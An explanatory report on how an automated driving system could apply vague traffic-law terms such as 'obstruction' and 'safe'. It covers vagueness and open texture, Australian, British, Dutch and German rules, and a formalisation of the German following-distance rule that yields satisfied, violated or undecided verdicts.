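# Defining "obstruction" and "safe" so that a self-driving car can apply them

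## What a computable definition of an everyday word has to do

Traffic law is written in ordinary words. A driver must not cause an obstruction, may overtake only when it is safe, and must have a clear view and drive at a reasonable speed. People apply these words by judgement, usually without noticing. An automated driving system, the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver, can apply them only by computation. A computable definition is a procedure that takes the system's information about a scene and returns one of three results: the term applies, it does not apply, or the case is undecided. "Obstruction" and "safe" are hard to define this way, and a common street scene involves both.

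A delivery van has stopped in a narrow street with its hazard lights on while someone carries boxes from it into a shop. A self-driving car comes up behind it. A solid line, which drivers may not ordinarily cross, divides the lane from oncoming traffic. Most human drivers would look past the van, wait for a gap and go round. Before the car can do the same, its software has to determine whether the van is an obstruction and whether passing it is safe. The first question matters because traffic codes commonly allow drivers to cross the line to get round an obstruction.

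### From sensors to a manoeuvre

Driving software commonly divides its work into perception, prediction and planning. Perception combines data from cameras, radar and laser scanners with a stored map to describe the scene, such as a stationary van of a certain length and width eleven metres ahead, a person beside it and a solid line to the left. Prediction estimates where the moving things will probably be over the next few seconds. Planning compares possible paths for the car, discards those that would hit something or break a rule, and picks one of the rest by weighing progress against risk and comfort. The cycle repeats many times a second. Some systems train a single network to do most of this at once, which makes it harder to find where to add a rule.

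A self-driving car has to apply a word such as "obstruction" after perception and before planning. Perception detects obstacles, which are physical things or surfaces that the car should not drive into or over. A stopped van is an obstacle whatever its legal standing. It is also an obstruction if it blocks the path in a way that justifies going round it. That depends on facts that no single camera image contains, such as how long the van has stood there, whether it is about to move and what is in front of it. A van at the back of a queue for a red light looks much like a van that is unloading. Perception also makes mistakes, so the definition has to accept uncertain inputs, such as that the van is probably stationary and its driver's seat is probably empty.

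### Several meanings in each word

"Obstruction" and "safe" each have more than one sense, and these must be separated before either word can be defined. An obstruction may be a thing in the car's way, or it may be the car itself when it blocks others without good reason, as one of Google's test cars did by driving too slowly. A car waiting behind a van can start holding up the street within a minute if its software never rates the pass as safe enough.

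"Safe" can describe even more things. A gap in the oncoming traffic is safe if it lasts long enough for the car to get by. A place to stop can also be safe, as can the whole manoeuvre, which depends partly on the person with the boxes because he may step out from behind the van. People also call a vehicle safe because of its design or accident record, but that doesn't determine whether it should make this pass now.

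The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes this kind of problem from vagueness by whether a speaker can clear it up by choice. "Child" may mean someone's offspring or a young person, and a speaker can say which he meant without leaving ordinary usage. But he cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. "Tall" is relative, since a height that is tall in one group may not be in another. Naming the group helps, though borderline heights remain within each. "Obstruction" looks ambiguous like "child", and "safe" looks relative like "tall". An engineer can deal with both by writing a separate definition for each meaning, but each definition then runs into the difficulties that follow.

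### Vagueness and open texture

A word is vague when there is no sharp boundary between the cases where it applies and the cases where it does not. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, gives the example of a rule that drivers must have their lights on after dark. The rule is clear at midnight and vague at dusk, and whoever drafts it knows in advance that dusk will be a problem.

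An old paradox shows why more careful thought does not remove the problem. *Law and Language*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with tyres. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber does not make a tyre bald if it wasn't already. Repeating that step leads to the conclusion that no tyre ever goes bald, so nobody can break a rule against careless driving by driving on bald tyres. The same argument applies to the gap in front of an oncoming car, shortened a centimetre at a time. Lawmakers often block the argument by setting a number, such as a minimum tread depth. A programmer has to do something similar, because at some point the code will treat one gap as long enough and a gap one centimetre shorter as too short.

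The verdict "undecided" helps less here than one might hope. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its entry on vagueness, a buffer zone between true and false needs borders of its own, and those are as hard to place as the border it replaced. A graded answer is another possibility. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates it with "tall": suppose that the threshold for being tall itself varies, following a bell curve centred on 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5. The probability that a man of height *h* counts as tall is then

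P(tall) = Φ((*h* − 180) / 5),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 180 centimetres this gives 0.5, at 185 about 0.84, at 190 about 0.98. A curve like that may be a fair picture of how the verdicts of different speakers, or of one speaker on different days, are spread. But a car cannot carry out 84 per cent of an overtaking manoeuvre, and the planner still needs a cut-off.

A better reason to keep "undecided" is that further inquiry can settle some borderline cases. These cases are borderline only relative to one way of finding out. People may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, for example, but calculating his body mass index may settle it. Other cases are absolute, meaning that no inquiry would settle them. Much of the doubt about the van is relative. The car can wait ten seconds, or edge forward until its cameras show whether anyone is in the driver's seat,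 so "undecided" can be an instruction to look again. Where the doubt is absolute, looking again wastes time, and somebody has to stipulate an answer beforehand.

Open texture is a different weakness. A word may be clear in ordinary cases and still leave unforeseen cases unsettled. The idea came into law through the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. An ordinary car falls in the core of the rule. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in what Hart called the penumbra, where the word alone does not settle whether the rule applies. The term "open texture" comes from Friedrich Waismann, who argued that even the most precise word can become vague when something unexpected turns up. Schauer insists that open texture is distinct from vagueness, and complains that a generation of law professors has used the two terms as synonyms, partly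 because of Hart's own wording.

The word "driver" is an example of open texture. It gave very little trouble for about a century, until engineers built cars that steer themselves and it became unclear whether the driver is the person in the front seat, the machine or perhaps the manufacturer. Nobody had this case in mind when using the word, which is a different problem from the fuzzy edge of a word like "dusk". Engineers can plan for vagueness by choosing a number, but the most they can do about open texture is to make the procedure return "undecided" when the scene is unlike anything they provided for, and such scenes are difficult to recognise.

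Hart's critic Lon Fuller also asked about patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller thought that one could not tell whether the rule covered the truck without asking what the rule was for. On Schauer's reading, the example works only because the truck plainly is a vehicle; no one would wonder whether the rule covered a memorial bed of poppies. So applying the ordinary meaning of the word does produce an answer, but it may be the wrong one. The solid line in the street raises the same problem. Its meaning is clear, but a car that obeyed it to the letter could sit behind the van all morning.

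Courts decide borderline cases by looking to the law's purpose, and they do not always agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes *Garner v Burr*, a 1951 English case about a law that made it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on his chicken coop and pulled it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was a vehicle for the purposes of the Act, which aimed partly to protect road surfaces. Both courts could cite a respectable principle. The magistrates could argue that criminal law should reach only what it clearly forbids, and the appeal court that judges should give effect to what Parliament was trying to do. Neither a dictionary nor a better description of the coop would have settled which principle to apply.

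"Safe" may be harder to define than "vehicle", because it has much less of a settled core. Schauer's example of an entirely vague rule is the requirement that one's speed be "reasonable" and "prudent", which was the law in Montana until a court struck it down in 1998. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that such abstract standards are not vague at all, because they require people to work out a theory of the care that drivers owe one another, and that theory determines where any necessary line falls. He has a point, since applying "safe" does require a view about how much risk one may impose on strangers, and no measurement supplies that view. But no plausible theory of careful driving separates one tyre in the earlier series from the next. An engineer who defines "safe" therefore needs both a view about acceptable risk and a number that the view does not fully determine.

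### A traffic code as a test case

Dutch law illustrates how much a real traffic code relies on vague everyday words, and it is a convenient example because it is compact and resembles the law of other European countries. Its two main layers are the Road Traffic Act of 1994 and, below it, the Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations of 1990. Article 5 of the Act prohibits behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes or may impede other traffic. Danger and impediment are close in meaning to "unsafe" and "obstruction", and both terms leave much open to interpretation. The article covers bad driving that no specific rule addresses. It also works as an unwritten exception to a specific rule when following that rule would create danger or hold people up.

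The Regulations are more concrete, but they still contain open-textured terms. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", which has to mean as far right as is reasonable in the traffic. They may use the hard shoulder only in an emergency and the horn only to avert danger, and they may not make unnecessary noise. Several rules about lights depend on whether something seriously impairs visibility.

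Other terms are easy for people to apply but hard for machines. Examples include tunnels, cycle lanes, roundabouts, being "just before" a crossing or "at a short distance" from another vehicle, and a pedestrian who moves with difficulty. Another is the distance a driver can see to be clear, within which Article 19 requires him to be able to stop. The meanings of these expressions are mostly settled, and the main difficulty is recognising what they describe from sensor data. Better sensors and more training examples help with that, but they don't help decide what ought to count as an emergency. "Blocking" a crossing and "obstruction" involve some of both difficulties, deciding what counts and recognising it.

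Machines recognise far more than they did when legal writers took up the subject. In 2014 the software in Google's cars detected pedestrians as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels and could not have recognised a police officer waving for traffic to stop. As late as 2017 a writer could reasonably describe the automation allowed on ordinary roads as cruise control, parking aids and lane keeping, and doubt that a car could tell one type of vehicle or person from another. Companies such as Waymo now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, and sorting road users into types is a routine part of perception. Gestures and eye contact are subtler, so some of the old caution probably still applies to them.

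Traffic law is easier to encode than most law, even though it contains open terms. It governs a fairly simple and predictable world. People have to coordinate at speed, so lawmakers had to write precise rules. The rules are few, change slowly, and rarely mention a driver's state of mind. Where two rules conflict, the code often states which prevails. Most situations a car meets are also routine, unlike the disputes that reach a court.

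Liability law is less clear-cut. A Dutch motorist who hits a pedestrian or cyclist is liable unless he proves *force majeure*, which courts seldom accept. The decided cases yield relevant factors more than rules, but they do imply that the car should take every reasonable measure to avoid such collisions and should expect other people's mistakes. One court remarked that it is not unusual for cyclists in a city like Amsterdam to ride in the dark without lights, so a definition of "safe" that assumed cyclists obey the law would fail there.

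Even a complete encoding of the law would not tell the car everything about how to drive. The car's purpose is to get from one place to another, and it has to consider social convention and common sense as well as the law. Drivers in a column moving slightly above the limit usually keep pace with it. Drivers also pass a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden, if nothing is coming the other way. The car's behaviour is therefore more accurately called rule-guided than rule-governed. That seems right as a description of good driving, but it means the engineer needs some account of when a departure from the law is acceptable, in addition to the legal answer itself.

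### Three designs and one common need

Research in AI and law, the field that builds computer models of legal reasoning, offers three designs for making a car comply.

- *Building compliance in*, or regimentation. Engineers design the system so that unlawful behaviour cannot occur, and verify this before the car goes on the road by comparing its behaviour with a model of correct driving. The car itself does no legal reasoning. The difficulty is that nobody can foresee every street.
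- *Reasoning about the law*. The car carries the rules in explicit form and works out, as it drives, what they require. It can combine rules in situations that nobody listed, but it will not notice the need for an exception that nobody wrote down.
- *Training*. The car learns lawful behaviour from a large number of examples. Google described its approach in 2016 in roughly these terms, as giving the car basic capabilities and then a great deal of practice. Testing can show that such a car usually complies, without guaranteeing it. That the car cannot explain itself matters less than it would for a judge, since its task is to behave lawfully and a log of its internal actions may be enough if a case comes to court.

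There is a good argument that all three designs, not only the reasoning one, need a formal statement of the law, meaning one in a language exact enough for a machine to draw conclusions from. Someone has to check a regimented or trained car against the law, and check it again when the law changes, which means linking the car's behaviour to the rules behind it. But a piece of behaviour usually depends on several rules. Whether a Dutch driver must keep to the rightmost lane depends on the general duty to keep right, on an exception for motorway traffic jams, and on whether a police officer is signalling something else, which overrides both. Finding the correct answer requires applying the rules together, and doing that reliably takes a formal version. Lawmakers could also use it to find conflicts they had overlooked.

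The argument works for the structure of the rules but much less well for the words in them. A formal rule might let the car cross the line if the van is an obstruction and passing is safe. The rule treats each condition as either true or false, but it doesn't help decide whether the van is an obstruction or whether passing it is safe. Programs that reason from precedent are unlikely to resolve these doubts, because the Dutch case law is too sparse and varied to guide a moving car.

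The car may not need the full legal meaning of "safe", only a policy that keeps it within that meaning, such as accepting only gaps much longer than any court would demand. Industry and government could agree on such policies as standards. But Article 5 prohibits impeding traffic as well as endangering it, and a car that uses a very strict definition of "safe" will wait too long behind too many vans. A workable definition therefore has to limit both unsafe passing and unnecessary waiting.

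Defining "obstruction" and "safe" for a self-driving car starts with identifying the facts each word depends on and which of those facts the car can observe. The definitions then need exceptions and priorities between rules. After that, they need numbers and classifications for following distances, objects in the road and places to stop. Human driving can supply some of the thresholds and be used to test them. Language models may do some of the interpreting. Someone with the authority to settle what the words mean has to do so and publish the definitions in a form that machines can use.

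## Listing the facts that "obstruction" and "safe" depend on

Defining a word starts with how people already use it and what they need to know to use it. For "obstruction", most of the evidence is legal, because legislators have written definitions and exceptions and courts have applied them to particular vehicles. Traffic codes also use "safe" often but tend not to define it, so the more useful evidence comes from linguists, who have studied what information a listener has to supply for the word to have a definite meaning.

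### The legal meaning of "obstruction"

The Parliamentary Counsel's Committee's *Australian Road Rules* (2023) is a model traffic law with a dictionary at the back. It has no legal force by itself. The National Transport Commission's *Australian Road Rules* page explains that the states and territories copy it into their own legislation, not always exactly, and can add local rules.

Under the dictionary entry, "obstruction" includes a traffic hazard but not a vehicle "only because" it has stopped in traffic or is going more slowly than others. Because the entry uses the word "includes", other things that people would ordinarily call an obstruction can also count. A rule about roundabouts gives a parked car and roadworks as examples. "Only because" limits the exclusion to cases where there is no other reason to call the vehicle an obstruction, so a car that has stopped in traffic and then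 broken down can still be one.

For a car stuck behind a van, the main rule that uses the word "obstruction" is rule 139. It allows a driver to cross the dividing line to avoid an obstruction if he has a clear view of approaching traffic, if crossing is "necessary and reasonable, in all the circumstances", and if he can do it safely. A solid line doesn't forbid crossing, but the driver must take the hazard of crossing it into account when deciding whether crossing is reasonable.

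Whether a car may cross the line can depend on whether the thing ahead is an obstruction or just a slow vehicle. The Rules let a driver cross a broken line to overtake, which means passing another driver who is travelling in the same lane or line of traffic. A driver may not cross a single solid line to overtake, but may still cross it to avoid an obstruction. A car behind a street sweeper moving at walking pace therefore has to stay behind it if the sweeper is only slow. The car may go round a van whose driver has gone into a shop, although the two situations can look much the same for the first few seconds.

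Under rule 125, a driver must not "unreasonably obstruct" another driver or a pedestrian. Being stopped in traffic is again no offence by itself, and neither is driving slowly, unless the speed is abnormally slow in the circumstances. The example is someone doing 20 km/h for no reason where the limit is 80. The dictionary entry differs slightly because it has no exception for abnormal slowness. The driver doing 20 is therefore breaking rule 125, but the drivers behind may have no right to cross a solid line to pass, unless a court would call the slow driver a traffic hazard.

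The Rules also use "blocked", which has a different meaning from "obstructed". A driver must not enter an intersection if he cannot get through because the intersection or the road beyond is blocked. Examples include congested traffic, a disabled vehicle and a fallen load. A queue can therefore block an intersection without being an obstruction. If an engineer treated the two words as synonyms, the car would either drive round queues or stop in the middle of intersections.

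The Parliamentary Counsel's Committee could define a term exactly when the subject allowed it. For example, it defined "night" as the time between sunset and sunrise, so dusk counts as night. Its definition of "obstruction" is open-ended, probably because no single measurement can determine whether something is an obstruction.

The British counterpart, regulation 103 of *The Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986* (1986), is shorter. It forbids anyone in charge of a motor vehicle or trailer to let it stand on a road so as to cause "any unnecessary obstruction of the road". It applies only to standing vehicles, so it doesn't cover a car that crawls along. It has no exclusion for queues, so only the word "unnecessary" can exempt a driver who has to wait in one or at a red light. The regulation doesn't list what makes an obstruction necessary.

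In *Carey v Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset* (1995), the Court of Appeal held that a vehicle can be removed under a different set of regulations only if it obstructs people using the road, not merely the road itself. If the same reasoning applied to the delivery van, it would matter whether anyone wanted to get past. A van in an empty street at four in the morning might not be an obstruction, even though it takes up as much road as it does at noon.

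Commercial Motor reported another case, *Ellis v Smith* (1962), that depended on time. A bus stood at its own stop for so long, because the relief driver was late, that it became an unnecessary obstruction, even though the place and the vehicle were both proper. Commercial Motor also described an older case that is closer to the van. In 1898, a co-operative store had six vehicles loading and unloading almost continuously in a street less than 20 feet wide, and they obstructed both the footway and the roadway. Each vehicle was doing what the delivery van does, and the difference was the narrow street and the near-constant loading.

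Commercial Motor explains that people have a right to travel along a highway, and that using it unreasonably, or in a way that stops others from travelling along it, is an obstruction. Some British offences also depend on a person's state of mind. Leicester City Council lists the offence of wilfully causing an obstruction in a public thoroughfare, and a vehicle's position alone doesn't show whether an obstruction was wilful.

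German law uses *Hindernis* for an obstruction in the sense of a thing in the way and *Behinderung* for obstruction in the sense of hindering others. Section 1 of the German road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, requires road users not to hinder others more than the circumstances make unavoidable, which leaves about as much to judgement as the British "unnecessary". Under Section 6, a driver who wants to pass a narrowing, a *Hindernis* or a stopped vehicle on the left must let oncoming vehicles through first. Because the section lists stopped vehicles separately, a driver doesn't have to decide whether a stopped van is a *Hindernis* to know who goes first. Similarly, an engineer doesn't need to make the car answer such a question when it would do the same thing under either answer.

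### What a listener supplies to understand "safe"

The linguist Charles Fillmore held that many words can be understood only through a frame, a typical situation with roles in it. He and the lexicographer Sue Atkins worked out the frame behind "risk". According to Knowles, in *The riskiness of Risk*, they had some 1,770 examples of the word from a 25-million-word collection of texts. The frame contains a person, something the person values, a harm that might come to it, and often a choice that exposes it to that harm for some gain.

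Most sentences with "risk" mention only part of this, and the listener easily infers the rest. A driver may risk his licence (the valued thing), risk a collision (the harm) or risk a quick pass on a bend (the action he chose). The verb also describes no particular movement. A driver who risks a collision is doing something else, such as overtaking, and "risk" is a comment on it. A camera can record the overtaking, but not a separate event of risking. The person who makes the choice may also not be the one who would get hurt, which matters a good deal when a car makes the choice and a pedestrian could be injured.

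"Safe" works similarly. *Conceptual Blending and the Mind's Hidden Complexities* (Fauconnier and Turner, 2002) compares "the child is safe", "the beach is safe" and "the shovel is safe". If a child is digging in the sand, the child is the one who might get hurt, the beach is where it might happen, and the shovel is what might cause it. If the child is known for breaking toys, the shovel could also be the thing in danger. Fauconnier and Turner conclude that "safe" prompts people to think of scenarios of danger that suit the noun and the context, rather than assigning a property to the noun.

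Fauconnier and Turner (2003) later set out the steps in *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning*, using the label "dolphin-safe" on a can of tuna. The reader starts from the actual situation, puts the dolphin into a general frame of danger, and so imagines a situation in which fishing harms a dolphin. "Safe" expresses the difference between the two situations. The wording does not determine the dolphin's role, so in "dolphin-safe diving" the dolphins might be guarding human divers, or the divers might be copying the way dolphins swim.

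This is fairly encouraging for an engineer, because it turns "safe" into a comparison that software could make. The car already predicts what is likely to happen next, and it can check that prediction against a set of harms. But somebody has to specify the harms first, and the frame doesn't include a threshold for how likely a harm can be before the pass is no longer safe.

"It is safe to pass the van" can be true or false only after somebody specifies at least four things: safe for whom, from what, over what period, and given what actions by others.

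At 20 km/h the car's passengers would probably survive most mistakes, but the man carrying boxes or a cyclist coming the other way might not. A definition of "safe" that mentions only collisions would approve a pass that forces the cyclist to swerve into the kerb, or one that the van driver interrupts by opening his door. The period the definition covers has to run at least until the car is back in its own lane. If it ends when the car draws level with the van, the software can approve passes it can't finish.

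Other drivers' behaviour can change whether a pass is safe, even when everything in view stays the same. Suppose the self-driving car needs five seconds to get past the van and back into its lane. In that time, an oncoming car travels about 69 metres at 50 km/h and about 83 metres at 60 km/h. If the oncoming car starts 80 metres from the point where the self-driving car pulls back in, there is just enough room to pass at the lower speed but not at the higher one. A definition of "safe" therefore contains an assumption about how other people drive, even if it is unstated.

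The Australian rule on following distance settles some of this. A driver must stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop safely and avoid a collision with it. The rule identifies the harm as a collision, but doesn't specify how hard the vehicle in front might brake. Rule 139 requires only that the driver can cross the line "safely", so the driver must decide all four things.

The same omissions can distort a survey. Fauconnier and Turner observe that people who judge an expression out of context still imagine a minimal context, usually from the strongest defaults. If researchers show people a gap in traffic and ask whether it is safe, without saying for whom, some will probably think of the passengers and others of the cyclist. Their answers will then differ partly because they understood the question differently.

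### Eight things in a lane

One way to find the facts that "obstruction" depends on is to take a clear case and look for a single fact that would change the answer. The table does this for eight things a car might find in its lane on a two-way road, where it would have to cross the centre line to get round them. The answers apply the Australian definition, read with the purpose of rule 139 in mind.

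| Thing in the lane | Is it an obstruction? | Fact that would reverse the answer | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | No, the car can drive over it | There is a brick in the bag | Object properties |
| Fallen branch | Yes | It lies low enough, and in the right place, for the car to pass over it without touching it | Physics |
| Queue of cars | No, they have stopped in traffic | The drivers have parked and walked away | Intentions |
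| Double-parked van | Yes | The driver is back in his seat and will pull out in a few seconds | Timing |
| Flooded dip | Yes, as a traffic hazard | The water is only three centimetres deep | Physics |
| Fire hose | Yes, although the car could get over it | Firefighters have put a ramp over it for traffic | Purpose of the rule |
| Resting dog | Yes | In this village dogs lie in the road and get up when a car comes slowly | Local custom |
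| Police officer | No, the car has to stop for him | He is dealing with a crash and waving traffic round him | Law |

Some of these answers are debatable. One could say that the van remains an obstruction until it moves, and that its driver's return only makes crossing the line unnecessary. The car should wait in either case, but the choice affects whether the programmer puts the driver's return into the definition of "obstruction" or into the separate test of whether crossing is necessary. If the programmer puts it in neither, the car will pull out just as the van does.

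Engineers are most familiar with facts about physics and object properties, including weight, hardness, depth and the car's own ground clearance. Even these often can't be seen directly. A driver judges that a bag is empty from the way it moves in the wind, and judges the depth of a flood from the kerb or from the previous car that went through. How well a self-driving car can infer the same facts from its sensors is a separate problem.

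Intentions matter because the exclusion for vehicles "stopped in traffic" depends on whether the driver means to go on when they can, as drivers in a queue do, or has parked. Brake lights and someone in the driver's seat are fairly weak evidence that a driver means to go on, since people also sit in parked cars and leave their lights on. Timing differs slightly because the answer changes while the car watches, as with the late bus in *Ellis v Smith* or a taxi that stops to let someone out.

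What a police officer's raised hand means depends on the law. On camera, an officer standing in the lane with one hand up could look the same as a tourist hailing a friend. Australian drivers must stop for a hand-held stop sign and may not go on until the person holding it turns it away or otherwise indicates that they can. That person is there to stop traffic, so a car should not drive around them. The law also varies by place. In central Melbourne, drivers at some junctions turn right by pulling over to the left and waiting for the lights to change, a manoeuvre called a hook turn. Software from another city may classify a car waiting there with its indicator on as stuck, but its driver is following the local rule.

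Custom varies too, and usually nobody has written it down. In some streets, a van driver who double-parks expects a tap on the horn and will move at once, while in others people just go round. The dogs and drivers of a village may also have got used to each other when dogs sleep in the road. A car programmed to treat a sleeping dog as immovable will cross the line unnecessarily, but one programmed to expect the dog to move may wait for a dog that is ill or deaf.

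The fire hose is the hardest row for a definition built on measurements. It is low and soft enough for a tyre to go over, but drivers keep off it because they know what it is for, and that they might burst it or cut off the water. A camera can see the ramp over the hose, but the ramp matters only to someone who knows which harm it prevents. A definition that considered only damage to the car would treat the hose like a rope. The purpose of the rule therefore helps determine which other facts are relevant, and an engineer probably has to work out that purpose before writing the rest of the list.

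Better sensors would help most with the bag, the branch and the flood. In the other five rows, the deciding fact is mainly what people or animals will do, or what a rule permits and why. These rows are a small sample chosen for variety, and most of what a car meets in a lane on an ordinary day is probably much simpler.

### The qualification problem

We can list facts by looking for ones that reverse the answer, but we can't tell when the list is complete. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the qualification problem. His example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. You can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to use, and a reader will still be able to think of another.

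The same thing happens with the van. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that a stationary van with its hazard lights on and nobody in the driver's seat is an obstruction. The rule fails if a tow truck has hooked up the van and is about to pull away, if the van is on the back of a transporter waiting at a red light, or if the van drives itself and is standing in a queue of traffic. The programmer can add all three exceptions, but there will be more.

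This problem, unlike open texture, can arise even when nobody doubts what a word means. Everyone may agree, once they see the tow truck, that the car should not drive round the van, but nobody thought to write that down. Even a complete list would be of limited use on the road, because the car would have to rule out every exception before it moved, including those it could not check. People instead assume that things are normal until something suggests otherwise. McCarthy's own remedy, a method of reasoning called circumscription, lets a program make the same kind of assumption, so it doesn't have to check each exception separately. The program will still be wrong when an unlisted exception occurs.

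In practice, the operator can restrict the car to certain streets, speeds and weather, so it does not have to cope with every road in the world. When the car meets something it cannot classify, it can slow down, stop and ask a person for help. University of York's *Bounding the open context. Specifying safety requirements for automated driving* (2020) starts from the same difficulty, that developers cannot fully specify the car's environment when they design the system. It calls such an environment an "open context".

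Restricting where and when the car drives helps with some kinds of fact much more than others. Local law becomes manageable, since a developer has to include hook turns for a service in Melbourne but not for one in Sydney. An operator can learn the customs of a few districts, and can avoid most flooded dips by keeping the cars off the road in heavy rain. Restrictions help much less with intentions and timing, because every district has delivery vans, and fire hoses and police officers can appear on any street.

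The cautious default can make the car itself an obstruction, though this is acceptable if doubt is rare and somebody answers quickly. A more serious weakness is that the default only works if the software detects its own uncertainty. If it confidently misclassifies the hose as a strip of tar, the car drives on.

Even so, the reply seems broadly right as engineering policy. The list can be incomplete as long as the car notices most of the missing cases and waiting them out causes few problems. An operator can measure both conditions on the road, but not whether the list is complete.

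### What counts as a lane

This report has so far used the word "lane" without defining it. Botham and Ellims (2020), in *Issues with Rules for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, examine whether a vehicle that follows the rules of the road is always operating safely, especially among human drivers. They begin by asking "what is a 'lane'?" to highlight how hard it is to define a system's behaviour in terms a person would understand. The word is a good example because a lane sounds like something one could simply measure.

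The Australian dictionary defines a marked lane as an area of road between lines, studs or markers that is "designed for use by a single line of vehicles". The lines are visible, at least when they are clean and free of snow, but what the area was designed for depends on what a road engineer intended. At roadworks, the road may have both old and temporary lines, and a driver has to work out which set the road authority now intends him to follow.

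Many streets have no lane markings. The Rules refer to a "line of traffic" on these streets, meaning two or more vehicles travelling in line, even if they are stopped. A vehicle with no others nearby counts as a line by itself. Several rules depend on whether there is room for two lines, which varies with how wide the vehicles are and how close together people are willing to drive.

If the van stands half on the pavement in an unmarked street, the self-driving car may be able to pass it while staying on its own side of the road, and then it doesn't need rule 139. Whether the van blocks the lane depends on where the lane is, and in that street the lane may be undefined until someone decides how much room a line of traffic needs. In a marked street with cars parked all along the kerb, the markings show a nearside lane that no driver would try to use.

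Driving software often avoids the question by taking its lanes from a stored map. The mapmakers made these judgements, which remain valid until roadworks move the lane lines.

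## Breaking a term into parts the car can observe

A car cannot yet use a list of relevant facts, because many of them contain everyday words that also need defining. Engineers usually address this by decomposition, replacing a term with simpler ones, and then replacing those, until the sensors or a stored map can supply everything that remains. "Too close to the car in front" quickly reduces to a measured gap and a required gap. "Obstruction" takes more steps, and some lead to things that no sensor measures, such as whether a van driver intends to come straight back.

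In *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving* (2022), Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues describe how they broke down terms in the German road traffic regulations that matter on highways into parts a car can observe. They work at the German Aerospace Center and partnered with a carmaker, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires the system to obey the traffic rules of the country it drives in and the manufacturer to demonstrate that it does. Testing produces too many drives for a lawyer to assess each one, so a program has to do most of the assessing.

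### Two layers of terms

The lawyers first clarified the terms and rules as far as they could. The engineers then built the lower layer, an ontology, which is a machine-readable list of kinds of things, their properties and the relations between them. It contains basic terms such as "vehicle" and "in front of". The project treated these terms as observables because it assumed that a suitable perception system would recognise what they refer to. The ontology also records which kinds of things fall under others, so once it lists convoy vehicles as a kind of vehicle, every rule about vehicles applies to them too.

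The upper layer consists of atoms, the basic true-or-false statements that the engineers combined into rules. They defined the atoms using the observables, and added a small formal language for durations to handle terms involving time. For some of the rules, they built monitors, programs that check recorded driving against a rule. To run the monitors, they matched the observables in the legal ontology with quantities in a driving simulator's logs. In principle, somebody could apply the same rules to a real car's logs by redoing the matching.

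The car must calculate some relations before it can apply logical rules. For example, a laser scanner supplies positions, but the car has to work out whether one vehicle is in front of another from those positions, the lanes and the direction of travel. *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (2023) describes another ontology by Westhofen and others that adds such relations before applying logical rules. It also describes an ontology that contains both general and national traffic rules, so that a car can determine which rule applies from the situation and the region.

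### The distance rule

Section 4 of the German regulations requires drivers, generally, to keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop even if it brakes suddenly. Westhofen and colleagues picked out six terms from this rule: "distance", "preceding", "vehicle", "generally", "large enough" and "stopping behind". The lawyers defined these, and then defined the terms used in those definitions.

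"Distance" here means the space, or "gap", between the vehicles, though the word can also refer to time or to social distance. Whether it is "large enough" depends on the stopping distance, which is determined by speed, braking distance and the driver's reaction time. The shortest possible stopping distance depends in turn on the road surface, tyres, weather and temperature, and the project could only partly define it.

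"Generally" is harder, because it signals exceptions that no lawyer can list in full. Driving in a convoy is one, and moving off after waiting in traffic is another. The project therefore gave the word two versions. The necessary version holds wherever the rule applies, and perhaps in some other cases too. The sufficient version holds only where the rule certainly applies, and may miss some cases. In simplified form they are:

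- generallyₙ(*f*₁, *f*₂): neither vehicle belongs to a convoy.
- generallyₛ(*f*₁, *f*₂): neither vehicle belongs to a convoy, and *f*₁ is travelling faster than 10 m/s.

Ten metres per second is 36 km/h, presumably a speed at which traffic is no longer just moving off. With these two versions the project wrote the rule twice, once to detect that drivers have kept it and once to detect that somebody has broken it:

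**Satisfied:** for all vehicles *f*₁ and *f*₂, preceding(*f*₁, *f*₂) ∧ generallyₙ(*f*₁, *f*₂) ⇒ enough_distance(*f*₁, *f*₂)

**Violated:** for some vehicles *f*₁ and *f*₂, preceding(*f*₁, *f*₂) ∧ generallyₛ(*f*₁, *f*₂) ∧ ¬enough_distance(*f*₁, *f*₂)

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "if the left side is true, so is the right". When the "satisfied" formula is true, there is enough distance in every case where the rule might apply, so nobody can have broken the rule. When the "violated" formula is true, there is too little distance in a case where the rule certainly applies. If neither formula is true, the verdict is "undecided".

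The table applies the formulas to five pairs of vehicles, one behind the other and travelling at the same speed.

| Traffic | Gap | generallyₙ | generallyₛ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s, no convoy | Long enough | True | True | Satisfied |
| 30 m/s, no convoy | Too short | True | True | Violated |
| 5 m/s, no convoy | Long enough | True | False | Satisfied |
| 5 m/s, no convoy | Too short | True | False | Undecided |
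| 20 m/s, both in a convoy | Too short | False | False | Satisfied |

In the undecided case, two cars are moving at 18 km/h in slow traffic with a short gap between them. Neither is in a convoy, so the rule might apply, and the monitor can't report that the driver behind has followed it. But at that speed the sufficient version is false, so the monitor can't report a violation either. The cars may be moving off from a queue, when a short gap is lawful, or they may have been crawling for ten minutes.

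An engineer testing a car can pass such a case to a lawyer. A car on the road can often avoid the question by dropping back until the gap is long enough to change the verdict to "satisfied". Dropping back has few drawbacks on a highway but more in city traffic.

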